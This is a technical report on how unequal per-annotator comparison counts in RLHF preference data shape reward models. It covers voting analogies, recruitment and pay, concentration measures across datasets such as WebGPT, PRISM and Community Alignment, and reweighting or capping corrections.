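These cases qualify a statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that weighted majority rules with unequal weights violate anonymity. The article defines a rule by the decision it gives for each list of votes, so the rule with weights 49, 49 and 2 is ordinary majority rule among three people, which is anonymous. Unequal counts therefore do not always break preference anonymity if only the winner matters.

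But a reward model produces scores as well as a winner. When the two busy annotators agree on A, the pooled rate is 0.98 and the score gap is about 3.9. When one busy annotator and the occasional one agree on A, the rate is 0.51 and the gap is 0.04. From an evenly balanced starting model, the 0.04 gap leads to A 60% of the time at penalty strength β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. The occasional annotator's equal power and the sole control of the annotator with 51 comparisons therefore take full effect only when the penalty is very weak. Under a stronger penalty, each annotator's share of the comparisons is the better guide to their influence.

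### Approval voting and cumulative voting

Election reformers have argued about a similar problem in approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most votes wins. Someone who marks four candidates seems to get four votes, while a neighbor who marks one gets one.

Roberts, in *Approval voting satisfies "One man one vote" principle*, calls it a misconception that approval voting violates this principle. Suppose one liberal and two conservatives are tied. If one voter marks the liberal and another marks both conservatives, the race is still tied. Marking every candidate has the same effect as staying home. On this view, everyone casts a yes or a no on every candidate, so approving more candidates gives a voter no extra weight. The essay *Approval Voting* makes the related point that approving two of three candidates changes the relative totals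 exactly as a negative vote against the third would.

In *Approval Voting and the Good Society*, Brams (1993) suggests replacing "one person, one vote" with "one candidate, one vote", where each voter judges each candidate acceptable or not. He considers this more egalitarian than limiting people to voting for only one candidate.

The reply is sound for approval voting, with the small qualification that some ballots separate more pairs of candidates than others. A voter who marks k of c candidates separates k(c − k) pairs, so with four candidates, marking two separates four pairs and marking one separates three. But every voter may choose either ballot, and any ballot is cancelled by one that marks exactly the other candidates.

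A pool of comparisons lacks that safeguard. An approval voter can change the margin between two candidates by at most one vote, but an annotator who judges A against B 400 times can change it by 400, and a colleague with 25 comparisons can't cancel that. The reply fits better when an annotator judges 400 unrelated prompts once each, which is like voting in 400 elections. Even then, judgments on one prompt affect how the reward model scores responses to others, so the elections aren't fully separate.

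Equal-annotator weighting resembles the "equal and even" cumulative voting that Peoria, Illinois, uses for its at-large council seats, as FairVote's *Equal-and-Even Cumulative Voting in Peoria* explains. Each voter in a five-seat race has five votes, which are split equally among the candidates they mark. A single marked candidate gets all five votes, two get 2.5 each, and four get 1.25 each. Similarly, each comparison has a weight of 1/400 if its annotator made 400 comparisons and 1/25 if its annotator made 25.

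Peoria's voters choose how many candidates to divide their votes among, but an annotator may have judged 400 prompts because a developer assigned them. If both annotators have the same total weight, the one who did more work has a sixteenth of the other's weight on a prompt that each judged once. Approval voting gives people equal weight on each question, while equal-and-even cumulative voting gives them equal total weight. No weighting can do both when annotators make different numbers of comparisons.

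### Equal counts in theoretical guarantees

Many mathematical guarantees for preference learning rest on the assumption of equal counts, and how much that matters depends on the method.

Gölz and colleagues study distortion, the worst-case ratio of the average benefit users could get from the best possible model to the average they get from the trained one. Their strongest result is for Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF that looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats head to head. If a user picks their least valued response over their most valued one 1% of the time, the distortion is at most about 2.34. They state that this bound holds for any number of comparisons per user, but in their model every user makes the same number.

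As with the pooled rate, the guarantee still holds in large samples with unequal counts if the counts are unrelated to preferences and no one supplies a large part of the pool. If the counts are related to preferences, the guarantee applies instead to an average that weights each user by their number of comparisons.

That average can be far from the equally weighted one. Suppose a tenth of users each supply 81 times as many comparisons as each of the others, so that they supply 90% of the pool. They value A at 1 and B at 0, everyone else does the reverse, and all users choose their favorite 99% of the time. A wins about 89% of comparisons, so Nash learning serves A to everyone. The average benefit is 0.1, whereas serving B would have given 0.9. The ratio is 9, almost four times the guaranteed limit of 2.34. A weaker guarantee still holds for the equally weighted average. Changing from count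 weights to equal weights can increase the ratio by at most the largest count divided by the smallest, so the limit becomes 2.34 times that quotient, or about 190 in this example.

The sampling error in the same paper shrinks as the number of users grows. More comparisons from each user also reduce it, but only up to a point, because they still describe the same users' preferences.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that every annotator makes the same number of comparisons "to ease notation", and write that relaxing this is straightforward but makes the statements more cumbersome. The structure of their method supports this claim, because it fits a separate model to each annotator and takes a median of the results, so each person counts once however many comparisons they made. The number of comparisons affects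 only how precisely the method estimates that person's preferences.

Precision still matters for the proven guarantees that annotators gain little by misreporting and that the final model comes close to the best average benefit. Both guarantees have error terms that shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator. If counts differed, an annotator with 25 comparisons would presumably have an error term four times as large as an annotator with 400 whose questions covered the possible responses equally well. The bound on the average benefit uses the largest such term among all annotators, so the people who label least would limit the guarantee for everyone.

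In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) take exactly one comparison from each independently sampled user. Their algorithm learns a model that can answer members of different groups differently. It matches the best distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, even when groups overlap. The error for a group depends on the expected number of sampled users in it.

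Treating each comparison in an ordinary pool as a new user would undermine this in two ways. Within each group, busy members would count for more than occasional ones, as in the example with A and B. The error bound would also be too small, because 1,000 comparisons from ten people would be counted as 1,000 independent users, making the leading term ten times too small. There is a further problem for the version of the algorithm that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The proof requires the choice of question to reveal nothing about the next user's hidden preferences beyond what their group membership shows, but a returning user's earlier answers do reveal something more.

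A developer could restore the assumption by keeping one randomly chosen comparison from each person, if those people are a random sample of the users the model will serve. For the pool of ten people, that means discarding 990 of the 1,000 comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues similarly trained on one simulated comparison per respondent in a test based on people's ratings of four coffees. With that count fixed, the distortion in the worst-served group fell from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08.

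## How recruitment, pay and quotas decide who supplies the comparisons

Developers rarely choose directly how many comparisons each annotator supplies. The counts depend on whom they invite and admit, how they pay, and how much work they allow each person to do. Once collection ends, these counts determine each annotator's weight in the pooled likelihood, unless the developer corrects the weights before training.

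Annotator i's comparison count is a product of three things:

n_i = a_i · h_i · v_i,

where a_i is 1 if the developer admits the person and 0 if not, h_i is the number of hours they work, and v_i is the number of comparisons they make per hour. Recruitment and screening determine a_i. Work limits and people's free time affect h_i, and pay can affect both h_i and v_i.

Like the statistical work mentioned earlier, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes instead that the developer draws a random annotator for every query. Real counts can differ greatly from what random draws would produce. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. Their 56 contractors supplied 6,209 demonstrations (recordings of a person researching and writing an answer) and 21,548 comparisons. Random draws would have given each contractor about 500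 of these items, plus or minus a few dozen. The five most active contractors supplied about half of the data, roughly 2,800 items each, while the other 51 averaged about 270.

### Invitation and screening

People whom the developer never invites have no weight, and no later correction among the admitted annotators can give them any. Developers sometimes exclude people on informal evidence. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic invited people in the United States who held a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workforce and thought the quality was considerably lower, but they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

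Even a developer who wants a worldwide pool of annotators depends on who has signed up to the recruiting platform. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) searched Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, for fluent English speakers living in the country where they were born. The site had 6,584 eligible people in Africa, all in South Africa.

Screening then removes some of the people who accept. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about which responses were better and which content was sensitive. A test like this catches careless applicants, but it also turns away careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, members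 of this group agreed with each other 77% of the time, against 73% for the group that had passed. So the test doesn't seem to have been necessary to get annotators who agree with one another, though agreement rates can't show whether it changed which responses they preferred.

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the data company Scale AI checked its freelancers against a small group of trusted annotators. The trusted annotators judged a large number of items, and Scale AI kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' work and tracked how well each freelancer matched the agreed answers. If Scale AI acted on those scores, the trusted annotators influenced whose judgments counted, in addition to any comparisons they made themselves.

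Bai and colleagues judged annotators by their writing rather than by agreement, on the theory that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also choose well between responses. They had tried having annotators review each other's conversations, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choice between two responses was harder. A cutoff based on agreement would have removed some of the people doing the most demanding work.

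The researchers evaluated the writing of only the most prolific annotators, roughly 20 people who together accounted for about 80% of the data at that stage, and drew up a list of "select" workers whom they kept for the rest of the project. This group, which later included people from a second platform, grew to about 30 and regularly received high-priority tasks. Other MTurk annotators worked less regularly and mostly did "red-teaming", in which they tried to provoke harmful responses. The two groups therefore probably contributed different shares of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

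Other screening methods depend less on which response a person prefers. Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains choices by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, told these annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. During training, about 9% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Annotators who failed two were removed. Auditors also read annotators' written explanations for their choices, and in total the team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks. The auditors needed the explanations in English, so annotators who judged Hindi or Portuguese responses also had to know some English. Zhang's team warns that the data may not represent places where people speak no English.

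Screening and training a new annotator costs about the same whether that person makes ten comparisons or a thousand, which encourages developers to rely on a few people. Community Alignment's annotators each had to complete ten training tasks. At that rate, a developer who wants 1,000 usable conversations pays for 100 training tasks if ten people do the work, and for 1,000 if a hundred people do.

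### Hourly pay and pay per task

Annotators paid per task earn in proportion to n_i, the number of comparisons they make, so they earn more by working faster. Hourly pay is proportional to h_i, the hours they work, and doesn't increase with speed. If two people each work ten hours, one making 12 comparisons an hour and the other four, they make 120 and 40 comparisons under either scheme. But pay per task gives both a reason to speed up, and the faster person earns three times as much as the other.

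Anthropic's select group gives some evidence about the size of the difference. Anthropic recruited about half of the group through MTurk, where it paid per task, and half through Upwork, a freelancing site where it paid by the hour. The MTurk half usually made 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week. Because the two halves were similar in size, the average MTurk annotator made four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork annotator. Bai and colleagues explain that the MTurk annotators tended to take on more work and that per-task pay encouraged quicker conversations.

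(They also report that MTurk supplied about 80% of their datasets overall. This describes a platform, whereas the 80% from about 20 people describes individuals at an early stage, before the team had vetted anyone.)

The two halves differ in more than pay. The sites attract different people, and in the last phase of the project the Upwork annotators could also edit responses, which takes time. Still, the team found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people on hourly pay. If that is right, the annotators who took more care per comparison ended up with less weight overall, because the pooled likelihood gives hurried and careful choices equal weight.

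Pay per task also makes earnings depend on things the annotator can't control. Some of Anthropic's models responded more slowly, so annotators earned less per hour when testing those models. Annotators reported this, and the team raised the rate for those tasks.

Hourly pay alone does not produce equal counts. OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour, and five of them still supplied about half the data. A comparison took about ten minutes on average and a demonstration about 15, so a contractor who did a tenth of the comparisons and a tenth of the demonstrations at that speed would have worked for more than 500 hours, or about three months full-time. The other 51 contractors would have averaged about 50 hours at the same speed. Hourly pay gives annotators less reason to work faster (raise v_i) but does not limit their hours (h_i), so the developer has to set a maximum to limit them.

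Community Alignment's annotators also earned an hourly wage, from $28 to $90 depending on their country and education. A higher rate may lead people to work longer and supply more comparisons, or let them stop sooner and supply fewer.

### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the fraction of all comparisons that come from the k busiest annotators. WebGPT's top-5 share is about 50%. The top-k share is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of k and does not show how the remaining work is divided.

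Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works for comparison counts too. It is the average difference between two annotators' counts, divided by twice the average count:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |n_i − n_j| / (2 m² n̄).

It is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 when one person in a large pool does nearly everything.

The effective number of annotators is 1 / Σ_i λ_i², where λ_i is annotator i's share of the comparisons. The sum Σ_i λ_i² is the probability that two comparisons drawn at random from the pool, with replacement, came from the same person. If K people were equally active, that probability would be 1/K, so a pool with Σ_i λ_i² = 1/K is as concentrated as a pool of K equally active people.

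For the ten-annotator pool described earlier, in which two people made 400 comparisons each and eight made 25 each, the top-2 share is 80%, the Gini coefficient is 0.6 and the effective number is 1/0.325, or about 3.1. A pool with 200 busy and 800 occasional annotators in the same proportions would have the same Gini coefficient, because it measures how unequal the counts are regardless of pool size. But the effective number, which measures how few people the result depends on, would be about 308.

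Suppose that the annotators are a random sample of some population and that the number of comparisons each one supplies is unrelated to their preferences. The variance of the pooled rate Σ_i λ_i p_i across samples is then the variance of p_i between people times Σ_i λ_i². The pooled rate is therefore only as reliable as an average over 1/Σ_i λ_i² equally active people, even when thousands of comparisons make it look precise.

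OpenAI has not published all the WebGPT counts, but the top-5 share is enough to set an upper limit. Σ_i λ_i² is smallest when people within each group have equal shares, so give the top five 10% each and divide the other half evenly among the remaining 51:

Σ_i λ_i² = 5 × 0.10² + 51 × (0.50/51)² ≈ 0.0500 + 0.0049 = 0.0549.

The effective number is therefore at most about 18 out of 56, and it could be much lower. If one of the top five supplied 30% and the other four 5% each, it would be below 10. Nakano and colleagues give the 50% figure for demonstrations and comparisons together, so the limit for comparisons alone could differ somewhat.

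Bai's team at Anthropic had hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but by the same method, the effective number of people behind its data at the vetting stage was at most about 31. Twenty people supplied 80% of the data, so they contribute at least 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum of squared shares. The people who supplied the other 20%, however many there were, can only increase that sum, which lowers the effective number.

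Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to test how the size of a panel affects which language model it chooses. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from their samples of the US and UK populations, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how much everyone else in the sample liked that model. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less.

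Even panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that other people liked less than the models mixed panels chose. Panels of 100 white participants did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. The panels were choosing among 21 finished models, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm training on a concentrated pool does. It does suggest that a low effective number of annotators and a skewed pool are separate problems, and that fixing one can leave the other in place.

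### Limits on work per person

The most direct way to equalize counts is to give every annotator the same amount of work. PRISM asked each of 1,500 people for six conversations, which took about 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Some people misread the instructions, lost count or had technical trouble, so the dataset has 8,011 conversations instead of 9,000.

The designers therefore also released a balanced subset with 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people. They kept participants who had at least one conversation of each of three types (about anything, about their values, and about something controversial) and took either three or six conversations from each person, with equal numbers of each type. Given these totals, 977 people must have contributed six conversations and 269 must have contributed three. Counted in conversations, the effective number of people is about 1,180, or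 95% of the actual number. Balancing removed 1,342 conversations and excluded 254 people entirely.

Equal numbers of conversations still don't guarantee equal numbers of comparisons. PRISM participants rated up to four responses in the opening turn and two in each later turn, and they chose how long to continue, from two to ten turns. If a developer turns all the ratings into pairs, an opening turn with four responses gives six pairs and each later turn gives one, so a two-turn conversation contributes 7 pairs and a ten-turn conversation 15. Participants who have the longest conversations therefore get about twice the weight of those who have the shortest. A developer could avoid this by using only the opening turns.

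Repeated studies can also undo a limit on how much each person contributes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM participants back two years later for *PRISM-X*, and 530 returned. Each completed four rounds of conversations with four models at once, or about 16 conversations. Within each study, everyone had nearly the same workload. But if a developer merged the two datasets, each returning participant would have about four times as many conversations as someone who took part only once.

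Community Alignment had a looser design. Its 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four responses. Annotators completed a median of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, and the busiest completed 249 conversations. No conversation had more than four turns, so the busiest annotator made at most 996 comparisons, or 0.43% of the total. If no annotator's share λ_i exceeds λ_max, then Σ_i λ_i² cannot exceed λ_max, so the effective number of annotators is at least 1/λ_max, or about 230 here. The true figure is probably far higher, because the average of 65 comparisons per person is close to the median.

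| Data | People | Published distribution | Effective number of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | Top 5 supplied about 50% | At most about 18 |
| Anthropic, at the vetting stage | More than 20 | About 20 people supplied about 80% | At most about 31 |
| PRISM, balanced subset | 1,246 | Three or six conversations each | About 1,180 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 26 conversations, maximum 249 | At least about 230 |

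Companies collected the data in the upper two rows to build a model, while researchers designed the datasets in the lower two to study disagreement. A company under pressure to finish may see little reason to limit its best annotators to six conversations each.

### Quotas balance people, not comparisons

Developers who want a representative pool often set quotas by country, age or gender. A quota on people fixes a group's share of the annotators. The group's weight in the pooled likelihood also depends on how much its members do:

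weight of group g = (share of annotators in g) × (average count in g) / (average count overall).

Suppose half of 100 annotators are over 55 and make 40 comparisons each, while the younger half make 160 each. The older group then makes 2,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, which gives it a fifth of the weight. If older people prefer response A 80% of the time and younger people prefer it 30% of the time, weighting every annotator equally gives A a preference rate of 0.55. Pooling the comparisons gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, which makes A the less preferred response.

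These proportions are realistic. Upwork annotators were about half of Anthropic's select group and made 15–20% of its comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report that Community Alignment participants over 55 struggled with the software, needed help over video calls, and often submitted late or incomplete annotations.

Zhang's team gave its vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education. The vendor could usually invite people in the right proportions, but the people who did the work didn't match them. In India, 69% were men. The team ran a second wave of recruitment for underrepresented groups, then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity came within ten percentage points of the targets in every country. It gave up on balancing education. Because the subset balances the number of people, a group with the right number of members can still have too few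 comparisons. A second subset includes only people with at least ten conversations but sets no maximum, so a person with ten and a person with 249 both qualify.

PRISM's designers tried to recruit similar numbers of people from each region of the world, setting up 33 separate studies and capping most countries at 100 places. They also wanted representative samples of the US and the UK, for which Prolific required at least 300 people each. Those two countries supplied 727 of the 1,500 participants, nearly half. When the designers later tried to match the US and UK samples to census figures for combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, some of the targets were smaller than one person. The matched samples shrank to 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US.

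A developer could instead set quotas on comparisons, and stop collecting from a group once it has supplied its share. This would set each group's weight, but three busy members could still fill most of the quota for a group of 50. To prevent that, the developer would also need to limit how many comparisons each person can supply.

### Volunteers and product users

Volunteers decide how much work they do. OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to commercial chatbots, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write prompts and replies, rate messages and rank replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 625,000 completed tasks, an average of about 46 per person, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant part of the dataset.

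The project encouraged this by giving volunteers points for completing tasks and ranking them on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points for a reply depended on whether other users ranked it highly, and users could lose points when others voted a reply down. So the rewards favored people who did a lot and whose replies other active users liked. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the most engaged users' values are probably overrepresented. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The team advertised the survey on the project's chat server, so it probably reached active contributors more often than occasional ones. Its results are therefore a poor guide to the volunteers as a group, though they may better describe the people who had the most weight.

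For each prompt, the OpenAssistant team merged several people's rankings of the replies into one, using a method from election theory. This limits one person's influence on the order of replies to a single prompt. But across thousands of prompts, the power users took part far more often than anyone else.

Heavy contributors are less of a concern when a question has a correct answer. In *Kilonova Seekers*, an astronomy project, about 2,000 volunteers made more than 600,000 judgments about whether a spot in a telescope image was a real event or an error. Killestein, Kelsey and colleagues (2024) describe the work of their most active volunteers as a valuable contribution. Volunteers could still make the same mistake, and early on most of them mistook cosmic rays for real events until the team showed them additional images.

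Companies can also collect comparisons from their users. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, and its authors presume that OpenAI will use the answer to train a reward model. If so, the people who use ChatGPT most will tend to see the question most often and so supply the most comparisons.

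A small group of frequent users could supply most of the comparisons in such a pool. In PRISM's survey from late 2023, 1,253 people who had used language models said how often they did so: 110 every day, 316 every week, 291 more than once a month, 374 once a month and 162 less than once a year. For a rough calculation, suppose each day of use produces one comparison, and count these groups as 30, 4, 2, 1 and 0 days a month. The daily users, 9% of the people, would then supply about 60% of the comparisons, and the effective number of annotators would be about 290 out of 1,253. Many more people use chatbots daily now, so the figures for a current product would differ. A company could also even out the counts by showing the question less often to frequent users.

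On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to Arena votes and to PRISM, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and some open models did significantly better. They suggest several possible reasons, including Arena's focus on coding and other practical tasks, its narrower community and the different incentives of its voters. Unequal numbers of votes per visitor could also contribute, but that effect cannot be separated from the other causes by comparing overall rankings.

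### AI judges

A language model can also compare responses, and it can make far more comparisons than any person could. Developers call training on these comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback. An AI judge is not an annotator as this report uses the word, because it isn't a person, but the pooled likelihood gives each of its judgments the same weight as a person's.

A single judge can replace an entire pool of annotators. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and responses and had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose every preferred response, to test whether training methods can pick up particular values. This made sense because they were studying the effect of the candidate responses and wanted to keep the judging constant. On 120 comparisons that they labeled by hand, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time about one pair of opposing values and 78% about another. But using a single judge reduced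 every PRISM participant's share of the comparisons to zero and the effective number of sources to one.

Mixing AI and human judgments helps less than one might expect. If a single AI judge supplies half of the comparisons, its share alone adds 0.25 to Σ_i λ_i². The effective number of sources is then at most 4, even if a million people supply the other half. A developer who treats the judge as a measuring instrument may not mind, if it measures the right thing. However, one model repeats the same mistake on every similar prompt, so its mistakes don't cancel out as those of different people partly do.

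*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) found that human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, and scores from a group of AI annotators about 64%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that gap may no longer exist. But better accuracy would not reduce the concentration, because even a perfectly reliable judge would apply one standard to questions on which people disagree.

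Some researchers ask a model to imitate many different people, which makes the concentration harder to see. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o used the profiles of the 530 returning participants to play each of them, and made about 25,000 simulated judgments alongside 67,821 real ones. The simulation ranked the models in roughly the same order as the participants did, but it predicted individual choices much less accurately than the participants' own consistency would allow. Its simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones, and its choices were more strongly biased by where a response appeared on the screen than the participants' choices were.

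Kirk and colleagues made these judgments to test the simulation, and they conclude that simulated users cannot yet replace real ones. If a developer added the judgments to a training pool, one model would supply about 27% of the combined pool, but the records would list its judgments under 530 separate names. An effective number of annotators calculated from those names would be far too high.

### What developers record and publish

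Measuring each annotator's share of the comparisons requires a record of who made each one. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile, so anyone can compute these shares. Community Alignment is also broken down by annotator.

With records like these, researchers can check directly whether busy annotators change a result. Ghafouri and colleagues averaged one of their statistics in two ways, first weighting every pair of judgments equally and then weighting every annotator equally. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category, so heavy contributors hardly affected that statistic. They might still affect another statistic computed from the same data, as the covariance formula implies.

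Outsiders cannot run the same check on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators for the released dataset but note that it is not broken down by annotator and that the median number of conversations per person is unknown. Anthropic surveyed its annotators about their backgrounds but kept the responses anonymous, which made it impossible to calculate how much weight each demographic group had.

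*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, reports that 53% of the roughly 40 annotators for InstructGPT were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and that 75% were under 35. These percentages count each person once, so they would be the same even if the Americans had made half of the rankings. The effective number of annotators was at most about 40, since it can't exceed the number of people.

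The survey found no further information on hiring or selecting annotators for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. The 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned at the beginning name broad categories of people who supply feedback or data. Neither company appears to have published how many comparisons its current models learned from, how many people made them, or how unequal the counts per person were. Although privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, it is a weak reason to withhold the effective number of annotators, a single figure that identifies no one.

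## Giving every annotator the same total weight

If a developer recorded which annotator made each comparison, they can change the weights before training without collecting new data. The most direct correction is equal-annotator weighting, which gives every annotator the same total weight. It needs only one extra number per comparison, but it can make some estimates noisier, and small details of the training code can partly undo it.

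### Weights and sampling

Write i(k) for the annotator who made comparison k. The developer maximizes

Σ_k (1 / n_i(k)) · log σ( r(x_k, y_k⁺) − r(x_k, y_k⁻) ),

which is the pooled likelihood with one new factor. Each person's weights add up to 1. Medical statisticians use the same weights when they want every hospital in a trial to count equally, as *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains.

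Sampling can also give every annotator the same total weight. At each training step, the developer draws an annotator uniformly at random and then draws one of that annotator's comparisons. Each comparison by annotator i is drawn with probability 1/(m · n_i), so on average training follows the weighted objective. Statisticians worked out both the weighting and sampling methods in the early 2000s. According to *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, the two methods give the same answer in large samples, and weighting takes less computation.

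A developer who draws annotators uniformly and also divides by n_i corrects for the unequal counts twice. The two busy people in the ten-annotator pool then get about 1.5% of the total weight between them, instead of 20%. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives the general rule that, in training on many separate datasets, sampling and weighting together must give each dataset, on average, its weight in the intended objective.

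Another error arises when training code processes comparisons in small batches and rescales the weights in each batch to add up to one, as some code does. *FedShuffle* (2022) shows that this rescaling changes the objective, using an example with two randomly chosen datasets per round. Suppose a developer draws batches of two comparisons from the ten-annotator pool. In 64% of batches, both comparisons come from busy annotators, and rescaling gives these batches as much weight as any other. The two busy annotators end up with 66% of the total weight, and response A still wins even though eight of the ten people reject it. With batches of 64, the busy annotators get about 21% of the weight, so the error almost disappears. Dividing the weights in every batch by the same fixed number avoids the error completely.

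### Partial weights and caps

A developer can also choose a weighting between equal weight per comparison and equal weight per annotator. One option gives each of annotator i's comparisons the weight n_i^(−α), so that the annotator's total weight is n_i^(1−α). Setting α = 0 gives the pooled likelihood, and α = 1 gives equal-annotator weighting. At α = ½, a person with 400 comparisons has four times the total weight of a person with 25, instead of 16 times. The two busy annotators then have half the total weight, and A and B tie.

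The other option is a cap, which lets each person count for at most c comparisons. The developer can delete comparisons at random until nobody has more than c, or keep them all and weight each comparison by c/n_i for anyone whose total, n_i, is above c. Keeping them is better because the extra comparisons still make the estimate of that person's preferences more precise. In the ten-annotator pool, a cap of 100 produces a tie, any lower cap makes B win, and a cap of 25 gives everyone equal weight. Enforcing the cap of 25 by deletion would discard 750 of the 1,000 comparisons.

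Privacy researchers have studied how to choose a cap that provides user-level differential privacy, a guarantee that a published result would look almost the same if any one person's whole record were different. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person can contribute, so a single very active person makes the result noisier. A lower cap reduces the noise but discards more data. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off for counts of items in d categories. For one standard kind of noise, it shows that a good cap is the d/ε-th largest per-person count (rounding d/ε up), where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. The expected error is then at most twice what the best possible cap would give.

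For the ten annotators, this rule gives very different caps at different privacy levels. The two categories are wins for A and wins for B. At ε = 1 the cap is the second-largest count, 400, which changes nothing. At ε = 0.5 it is the fourth-largest, 25, which gives every annotator the same weight and, before the noise is added, makes B the winner. A developer who adopted the rule for privacy would therefore change whose preferences win as a side effect. Liu's team also measures error against the raw total, in which annotators with more comparisons count for more. That measure treats a shift toward equal weights as bias to be kept small, even though a developer who wants annotators to count equally is trying to produce that shift.

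Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, limit people's influence without deleting any records. They move each value toward the middle of its range, by an amount that depends only on how many records the person supplied, and prove that this gives the smallest worst-case error among methods that drop or clip values. In their experiments, it also had much smaller average errors than a widely used earlier method. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, then at ε = 0.5 the busy annotators' choices of A count as about 0.53 and their choices of B as about 0.47, so their extra comparisons act as near-ties. The average becomes 0.44, so B wins, though by less than under equal-annotator weighting, where the average is 0.26.

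*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, suggests the median number of records per person as a simple starting point for the cap. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, that would be 67 comparisons. The half of the annotators who made the most comparisons would then all have equal weight. In the other half, annotators who made fewer comparisons would still have less weight.

Enforcing a cap is easy if each record belongs to one person, as Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*. It is harder when several people share a record, as in preference data where one person writes a prompt and another judges the responses. Their algorithm keeps a shared record only if everyone it belongs to selects it, so nobody exceeds the cap.

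### The cost in precision

Unequal weights usually make an average noisier. Survey statisticians measure the loss with a formula due to Leslie Kish, which converts weighted observations into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones:

effective number of comparisons = (Σ_k w_k)² / Σ_k w_k².

With w_k = 1/n_i, the ratio is m² / Σ_i (1/n_i). For the ten annotators, this is 100/0.325, or about 308. Weighting annotators equally therefore seems to waste more than two thirds of the 1,000 comparisons.

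But Kish's formula treats the comparisons as independent observations of the same quantity. That is reasonable if all annotators have the same chance of preferring A. If those chances differ, 400 comparisons from one person give a very precise estimate of that person's preferences and no information about anyone else's.

To allow for this, suppose the annotators are a random sample from a larger population and that their comparison counts are unrelated to their preferences. Let τ² be the variance of p_i, the rate at which each person prefers A, between people. Let s² be the variance of a single choice by one person, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for someone who prefers A either 90% or 10% of the time. Annotator i's observed rate then varies around the population average with variance τ² + s²/n_i. If annotator i has weight w_i and the weights add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is

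Σ_i w_i² (τ² + s²/n_i).

The weights that make this smallest are proportional to

1 / (τ² + s²/n_i).

If annotators all agree, τ² is zero and the best weight is proportional to n_i, as in the pooled likelihood. If annotators differ a lot, τ² is much larger than s²/n_i and the best weights are nearly equal. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* uses weights of the same form for trials that assign treatments to whole groups of patients. The variance in those trials also has one part for differences between groups and another that shrinks as a group gets larger.

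In the ten-annotator pool, τ² is about 0.10. The variance is about 0.1026 for a busy annotator and 0.1060 for an occasional one, so the best weights differ by only about 3%, even though the busy annotator made 16 times as many comparisons. The table compares the standard errors, the square roots of the variances of the averages.

| Weighting | Standard error if everyone has the same rate | Standard error if rates vary as in the example |
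|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.009 | 0.183 |
| Equal-annotator | 0.017 | 0.103 |
| Most precise | 0.009 | 0.103 |

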